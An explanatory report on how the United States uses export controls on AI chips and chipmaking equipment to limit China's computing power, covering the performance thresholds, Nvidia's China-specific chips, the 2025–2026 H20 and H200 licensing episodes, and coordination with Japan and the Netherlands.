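# AI chips as a chokepoint: how the United States restricts China's computing power and directs chip investment to allies such as Japan

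## Why advanced AI chips can be withheld

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of these chips and the machines that make them. It has also used subsidies and diplomacy to attract new chip plants to its own territory and to allies such as Japan. President Joe Biden's administration started the policy, and Donald Trump's has kept some parts and relaxed others since January 2025. Supporters want to hold back China's armed forces and AI laboratories by limiting their *compute*, the computing power used to train and run models. Critics reply that the restrictions cost American firms sales and that China smuggles, rents or builds whatever it cannot buy openly. Both sides assume that a government can keep a mass-produced good from the world's largest manufacturing country, which is impossible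 for most goods but possible for AI chips because of how companies make them.

### What an AI chip does

A chip runs a neural network as a very long series of matrix multiplications, which involve multiplying large tables of numbers together and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally built to draw computer graphics, has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, adapted the design to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added units that multiply two four-by-four matrices in a single clock cycle, and over the years it moved to shorter number formats, 16 bits and then 8, which are less precise but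 faster.

One chip, or even a hundred, is too few to train the largest AI models. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, about the scale that the largest models reached by 2025. A single H100 would take more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand of them working in parallel, at half their peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, would finish in about four months. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months, while by their own measurements the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubles only every 1.43 years. At those rates, a laboratory that wants to keep up needs between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much chip time each year, even if it buys the newest chips.

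Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the most detailed public tally, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and a chip that is short of memory can run far below its rating. Most of the sales estimates behind the tally also have a range of about a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *Beyond Chips*, by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, uses Stanford's AI Index to attribute 96% of world capacity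 at the end of 2025 to three American designers: Nvidia (67%), Google (18%) and Amazon (11%).

### The supply chain, step by step

**Design.** Nvidia designs chips and has other companies make them. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), its annual report names Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as the manufacturers of its processors, three companies as its memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. To lay out billions of transistors, Nvidia's engineers depend on design software from a few vendors, chiefly the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA.

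**Equipment.** A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, depositing material, printing a pattern, etching it and inspecting the result. Five companies dominate the market for the machines that do this: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. The tightest chokepoint is lithography, the printing step. Factories print most layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China.

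**Materials.** Wafers, gases and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, come largely from Japan. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relays an estimate from the newspaper *Commercial Times* that Japan supplies over 70% of the world's photoresist and 95% of the high-end kind for EUV. China, by the same account, relies almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for the resists that chips of 7 to 65 nanometres require. (The nanometre label names a generation of manufacturing; smaller is newer.)

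**Fabrication.** TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Samsung and Intel are the only companies close to it. Processes of 7 nanometres and below accounted for 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025.

**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly because its chips are stacked right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make practically all of it. Memory is also improving the slowest, and its size and bandwidth on Nvidia's chips double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half the pace of arithmetic performance. A final step, advanced packaging, joins processors and memory stacks on a shared base through very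 dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the standard for AI chips.

Estimates of Japan's share of the chip materials and equipment markets depend partly on what they measure. The World Economic Forum's *How Japan's semiconductor industry is leaping into the future* (2023) gives Japanese companies 56% of the materials market and 32% of the equipment market. Fortune's *Japan adds chipmaking equipment companies to list of core business sectors* (2024) puts the materials share at 48%, and Koh's *Japan's Strategic Comeback in the Global Chip Race* (2025) puts the equipment share at 30%. The American Action Forum's figure for equipment is lower, at 24%, because it measures the value created inside Japan rather than the market share of Japanese companies. None of these totals captures Japan's leverage, because aggregate shares can understate dependence on one input that is hard to replace, as *The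 Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns, citing the OECD. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical together hold about 90% of the market for EUV photoresist, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*, and that seems harder for a buyer to work around than a one-third share of the equipment market.

### What makes a step a chokepoint

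A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. A government can use a chokepoint only if buyers have no quick substitute and its laws apply to the suppliers.

Scarcity of suppliers is the easiest of these conditions to measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a working paper by an economist at the State University of New York, measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and design software 2,030. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is about 2.4 for HBM. The table shows the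 market shares that Akimitsu compiled.

| Step | Share of the leading suppliers | Home of the leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | 86%, one firm | United States |
| Design software | 74%, three firms | United States; one has a German owner |
| Chipmaking equipment, all types | 70%, five firms | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | Netherlands |
| Silicon wafers | 90%, five firms | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
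| Leading-edge fabrication | 92%, Taiwan (2021 estimate) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, top firm | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | Taiwan |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | 99%, China | China |

Akimitsu also explains why losing an input is a far greater threat than paying more for it. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ%. Doubling the price of an input that accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost therefore adds only about a tenth of a percent. But if nobody will sell the input, the chip cannot be made.

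The political half of the definition comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They observed that global networks tend to grow into hubs and spokes, because each newcomer gains most by joining the node that everyone else already uses. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that some 11,000 banks use to send payment instructions. The United States and the European Union could together close it to a sanctioned country. Farrell and Newman add that the state needs suitable laws and agencies, and that where the hubs are spread over several states, those states have to act together.

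Farrell and Newman studied payments and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing, so whether their argument applies to chips needs checking. A chokepoint requires that few suppliers control a step and that the United States has jurisdiction over them. EUV lithography meets the first condition best and the second worst, because its only supplier answers to the Dutch government. Fabrication, packaging and most HBM are also in few hands and under Taiwanese or South Korean law, while design software and the AI chips themselves fall directly under American law. The panopticon effect, in which a state gathers information from a network's hubs, fits chips badly. A bank transfer leaves a record with SWIFT, but a boxed processor sends no record of where it goes, and the American Action Forum notes that enforcers cannot track AI chips at scale.

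Older chips, of 28 nanometres and larger, are not a chokepoint because factories in Taiwan, China, the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea all make them. These chips run cars and household appliances, and China's own manufacturers produce them in volume. If the United States refused to sell them, the seller would lose revenue and the buyer would go to another supplier. Farrell and Newman explicitly exclude commodities like these, which have many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Rented computing power is a weaker chokepoint than the chips it runs on, because cloud services score 1,410 on Akimitsu's index, below the threshold for high concentration. China also controls some chokepoints, and it began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

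The hardest condition to check is how long a buyer needs to find a substitute, because nobody knows until a buyer tries. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman disagree, but they claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term. For chips, the disagreement is about how many years China needs to build its own tools, memory and factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that if manufacturing became less concentrated, export controls would lose leverage in proportion.

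### The legal instruments

An *export licence* is a government permit to send a particular item to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need one and for which destinations. Its control list covers advanced AI chips above a set level of performance under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under entry 4A090. BIS also announces in advance how it will review applications. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception, so the requirement works almost as a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials consider each application without that presumption.

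The *Entity List* restricts exports to particular buyers. It names foreign companies, universities and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to ship them goods that other buyers in the same country can receive without one. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, in 2019.

Neither instrument would do much about chips that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The United States controls these through the *foreign direct product rule*, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. For example, BIS requires a licence for TSMC to sell a Chinese firm an AI chip that the firm designed, because TSMC's factories contain machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The rule applies even though neither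 the buyer nor the seller is American and the chip never enters the United States. A manufacturer that ignored it would risk penalties and the loss of its American machines and spare parts, which no leading factory can do without. When BIS extended the rule to Huawei's chip orders in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

The rule thus lets the United States use its control over equipment and software to control fabrication, which happens almost entirely abroad. The rule weakens if factories use less American technology. It also irritates allies, who see Washington regulating their companies. When the United States used comparable pressure over Iran in 2018, France's finance minister complained that the country was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Controls that allies adopt themselves are more reliable, and in early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict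 exports of some chipmaking equipment.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

BIS had most of these instruments well before 2022, but their aim changed that year. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the new aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" in which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

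If the United States aims for a fixed lead, each new generation of American chips frees an older one for sale, so the limit on what China may buy rises automatically. If it aims for the largest possible lead, officials have no set point at which to relax the limit and no guide to how much cost to American sellers is too much. Sullivan did not name China in that passage, though he later spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". His example was Russia, where he said sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced the army to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls, besides their preventive use, could wear down an adversary's battlefield abilities over time.

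Export controls were one of four pillars in the speech, alongside investment in science and industry, recruitment of technical talent, and alliances. For chips, these amount to two policies. *Denial* withholds chips, tools and services from China. *Steering* moves investment in chip plants and data centres toward the United States and its allies. The largest American instrument for steering was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed the month before, with $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. Sullivan noted that companies taking the money may not make investments in China that undermine American national security, a provision that serves both policies.

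## How the chip rules decide what China may buy

To decide whether a chip requires an export licence, BIS calculates a score from the chip's published specifications and compares it with fixed limits. Nvidia can calculate the score before it designs a product, and it has twice built chips for China that scored just under the limits. Both times, American officials then changed the test.

### The October 2022 test

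The original test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It took effect on 21 October 2022 and covered exports to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.
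- **A transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second.** This is the total traffic in both directions between the chip and other chips, leaving out memory.

Multiplying by the bit length offsets the extra speed a chip gains from shorter number formats. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

Both limits sat at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links to other GPUs carry 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, performs 989 trillion operations a second, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the H100's score at 15,824, more than three times the limit.

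A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia just had to stay below one of them, and it chose the transfer rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the A800 and H800 as basically the A100 and H100 with slower connections. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. It kept the H100's score of 15,824, but its links to other GPUs carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Its connection to the host server added about 128, bringing the total to roughly 528.

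The H800's slower links slow training, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Suppose an H100 spends a fifth of its time on these exchanges. On an H800 they take 2.25 times as long, so the whole job takes 25% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by scheduling exchanges while the chip is still calculating. A Chinese laboratory with H800s was therefore working with nearly the best chip in the world.

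### The October 2023 rule

BIS came to the same view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the first test offered "nearly comparable" ability to train models. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the transfer rate, so that a fast chip needed a licence however slow its connections were, and it defined *total processing performance* (TPP) more exactly:

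TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in matrix multiplication. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The H100's speed is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

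The rule also added *performance density*:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which factories use for advanced chips, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with older planar transistors.

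For data-centre chips bound for China, the two measures combine as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
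| Anything lower | Anything lower | Neither, under this entry |

Advance notice gives BIS and other agencies 25 days to object. The rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, if their TPP is below 4,800. Exporters must give advance notice for faster gaming chips.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several small ones. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4. A quarter of the design would have a TPP of about 3,956, below 4,800, and four of these smaller chips would match an H100. But each would still have a density of 19.4 and so would need a licence. To get below 5.92 with a TPP of 4,700, a chip needs at least 794 square millimetres of silicon, almost as much as an H100, for 30% of the speed. Because factories charge by the wafer, that silicon would also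 cost almost as much as an H100's.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, because BIS had seen reports of Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries.

### The H20 and the missing term

Nvidia's next Chinese model, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 limit.

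2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, which is below the 3.2 limit.

For the H20, Nvidia used the same large die as the H100 and left most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. The die had to be that large because, at a TPP of 2,368, anything smaller than 740 square millimetres would have pushed the density to 3.2 or higher. The H20 had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and needed neither a licence nor advance notice.

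| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other GPUs | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The formulas left out memory bandwidth, shown in the last column, which is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. The H20 has more of it than the H100. But arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, and there the H20 is a poor substitute, since it takes nearly seven of them to match one H100. The comparison is different for inference, which means running a finished model.

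A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them all, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for one user. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and can write at most 57. The arithmetic for each token, roughly 140 billion operations, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, although it does arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's speed.

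The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. Commercial services do handle many users together, but the chip must also reread a separate record of each user's conversation for every token, which also takes memory bandwidth. TPP alone is therefore a misleading measure of the H20's performance for a large and growing share of workloads.

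### The H20 licence of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 without changing the published thresholds. It told Nvidia on 9 April that the chip needed a licence for China and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to one company, which is quicker than amending a rule but gives other exporters no formula for checking their own chips. Nvidia had few other customers for the deliberately slowed chip and took a $4.5 billion charge.

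The ban lasted three months, until Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis was doubtful, and by the end of August the government had not written the arrangement into any regulation.

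By then the Chinese government had turned against the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses that might let outsiders locate the chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that the weaknesses existed. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few under the new licences.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

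On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. It matches the H100 in processing power and has faster, larger memory. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, puts the H200's TPP at 15,832, the same as the H100's apart from rounding, and its memory bandwidth at 4.8 terabytes a second.

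The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, while the new rule changes how officials review the applications. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The published test had not previously included memory bandwidth. Both limits are slightly above the specifications of the MI325X, which Introl lists with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

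The applicant has to meet these conditions, among others:

- American customers get priority. The exports may not delay any US order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers.
- The total computing power of a model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped of that model to customers in the United States since its launch.
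- The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to companies on the Entity List, and none of these may use them remotely.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, and the applicant must list remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
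- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment in the United States.

The 50% cap allows large sales to China at first. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could send one million to China. But the cap grows only while American customers keep buying the H200, and they are moving to newer chips.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and if Nvidia shipped it straight to China, officials would still presume that the license should be denied. To qualify for case-by-case review, the chips have to enter the United States first, where the government can collect its 25% payment. The January rule does not mention this payment. JD Supra calls it a fee, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United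 States on their way to China. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional objection to taxing exports, and it is due before China has let the chips in.

In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months on similar grounds. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. A member of Congress had passed on a similar warning in a comment on the 2022 rule. The policy that followed looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia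 stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the administration never allowed sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

The argument for selling the H200 assumed that China would buy it. On 13 January 2026, two days before the rule took effect, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Chinese companies wanted it, but their government was holding them back.

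Washington cleared sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Republic World. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understands that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, so the total limit may have been as high as one million. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters figure of more than 400,000 chips for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together, but does not make clear whether Washington or Beijing had approved them.

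Chinese officials allowed much less. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that they had told several companies to expect fewer than 200,000 chips in all for training models, and that they wanted the companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. This let companies use Nvidia's chips where Chinese ones were weakest and reserved much of the remaining demand for domestic suppliers.

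Deliveries were smaller still. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Two people told Reuters that by early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). If five companies had received 10,000 each, the mainland would have a twelfth as many as Hong Kong. The Hong Kong chips equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or just under 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock.

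Hong Kong may also explain an odd detail in James's account, that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so the chips could not simply go to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia. Chips held in Hong Kong would meet both conditions, because it is outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China.

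The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, for all Hopper chips, including the H200. Even if all of that revenue came from 600,000 H200s, they would have sold for an average of only $4,000 each. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s was on offer in the mainland's unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or $112,000 per chip). Even allowing for a very large mark-up in that market, $4,000 is not a believable price. Kessler's testimony in July makes it unlikely that Nvidia had sold most of the stockpile in earlier quarters. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded the sale of most of these chips, or the estimate is too high. The figure of 10,000 per company is better supported, because two separate reports give it.

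According to a single source, the unofficial price had roughly tripled in a year, which suggests that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips if they could. Beijing's block hurt the United States if Washington meant the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. If Washington instead wanted China to have less compute, the block served that goal, though it also hurt Chinese AI companies and reduced Nvidia's revenue.

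Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, had left the company the week before.

### What a limit on each chip leaves open

The thresholds raise the cost of computing power. A buyer restricted to slower chips needs more of them, along with more electricity, buildings and cabling, and the density limit makes each slow chip use more silicon. But the thresholds do not limit how many chips a buyer may order. Of the American rules described here, only the January 2026 rule caps quantity, and only for chips that need a licence.

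In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If the card qualifies as a product for workstations and not for data centres, its TPP must be below 4,800. At that ceiling, three million cards would have as much arithmetic speed as about 900,000 H100s, or 1.5 times that of the entire H200 stockpile in Hong Kong. The true figure is probably lower, because these are orders, not deliveries, and Beijing could block them too. Workstation cards also usually lack the fast links that large training runs need, so they would be more useful for inference, where each card can often work alone or in a small group.

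A threshold also cannot determine who ends up using a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on the ability to check users after the sale, detect chips diverted through third countries and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but do not themselves provide any of these. The January 2026 conditions partly address the checking of users, but they rely on descriptions supplied by the exporter and the buyer, which BIS says it will routinely check. The New York Times found that the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building northwest of Beijing. Company records linked its owners to a private equity firm that Washington had put on a restricted list in 2024, according to Cybernews. The Times counted dozens of approved companies with questionable ties, far more than the 10 buyers in the earlier Reuters reports, perhaps because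 its count includes firms that only handle or resell the chips.

A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. The thresholds apply to shipments, and until 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia announced its halt, Washington had not moved to restrict chip sales to data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

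## Chipmaking equipment and the need for Japan and the Netherlands

Limits on chip imports work only as long as Chinese factories cannot make comparable chips themselves. An AI chip is out of date within a few years, while a chipmaking machine can run for twenty. Suppose a lithography machine prints 200 wafers an hour, runs 70% of the time, and has to print each wafer 40 times. It then finishes about 30,000 wafers a year. At 25 working AI chips per wafer, that is over 750,000 chips a year, provided the rest of the factory keeps pace. If the United States blocked the chips but not the machines, it would delay China only by the time needed to build factories and learn to run them.

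### The machines that matter

A factory repeats the cycle of deposition, lithography, etching and inspection dozens of times for each chip. American companies lead in equipment for deposition, etching and inspection, although Japan's Tokyo Electron competes in the first two. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make almost all lithography machines. The Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99% of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

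The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

Smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the factory's skill but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The limit of this technique, called *immersion* lithography, is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a smaller aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

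The finest lines on a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide, too fine for a single immersion exposure. A factory can still make them through multiple patterning, which involves printing and etching every second line, then shifting the pattern slightly and printing the lines in between. Every extra exposure needs extra deposition, etching and inspection, so a factory without EUV depends more heavily on the machines for those steps too. Each exposure must also line up with the last one to within a nanometre or two. Governments have used this alignment error, called *overlay*, to decide which immersion machines need an export licence.

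China never received any EUV machines. SMIC, its largest chipmaker, uses immersion machines to make Huawei's AI processors, slowly and with many defective chips. Negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan have therefore centred on immersion machines since 2022.

### Why American controls were not enough

Suppose a Chinese factory buys 100 etching machines a year at $5 million each, 60 from an American company and 40 from a Japanese one. The United States then bans the American sales. If the Japanese company can expand its output to replace them, which trade officials call *backfilling*, the factory still gets its 100 machines, perhaps a little late. The American company loses $300 million a year in sales, and the Japanese company gains it. If the Japanese company spends 15% of its revenue on research, it has another $45 million a year to improve machines that compete with American ones worldwide.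 The United States can cut off the factory's supply only if Japan joins the ban.

Backfilling can happen even where no rival machine exists yet. Suppose a substitute for an American machine would cost $2 billion to develop. A newcomer might earn $20 million a year in China while the American company still sold there, and would need a century to recover its money. If the American company left, the newcomer could take the whole Chinese market, earn perhaps $300 million a year and recover the cost in under seven years. CSIS made this argument in early 2023, without these figures. It estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

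The estimate of decades now looks too long for some machines. ChinaTalk's 2026 newsletter analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may work more slowly and China could not quickly build enough of them. China is further behind in lithography. When CSIS wrote, the leading Chinese lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), trailed the Dutch and Japanese by more than 15 years.

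### The October 2022 rule and the January 2023 understanding

The United States acted alone on 7 October 2022, after consulting its allies. According to CSIS, it did not wait for them because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could before controls arrived, and because Washington wanted to show that it would bear the same kinds of costs it was asking its allies to bear.

BIS aimed the rule at factories making logic chips of about 16 nanometres or below, working memory of 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with 128 layers or more. The rule treated machines in two ways:

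- **Eleven types of advanced machine** needed a licence for any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories. BIS chose types for which no foreign substitute existed.
- **Other machines**, useful for both old and new chips, needed a licence only if they were going to a factory that made chips beyond the limits.

SMIC therefore faced a presumption of denial on almost all American equipment for its 14-nanometre factories, but could still buy ordinary machines for its 28-nanometre factories. BIS reviewed applications from South Korean and Taiwanese companies' plants in China case by case.

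Late in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published the terms, and some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because details remained unsettled. CSIS suggests that the governments kept quiet partly to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. Its sources confirmed that the allies would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from selling China replacements for restricted American equipment. CSIS inferred that the restrictions would begin at immersion lithography, and the rules that both allies published later in 2023 confirmed this.

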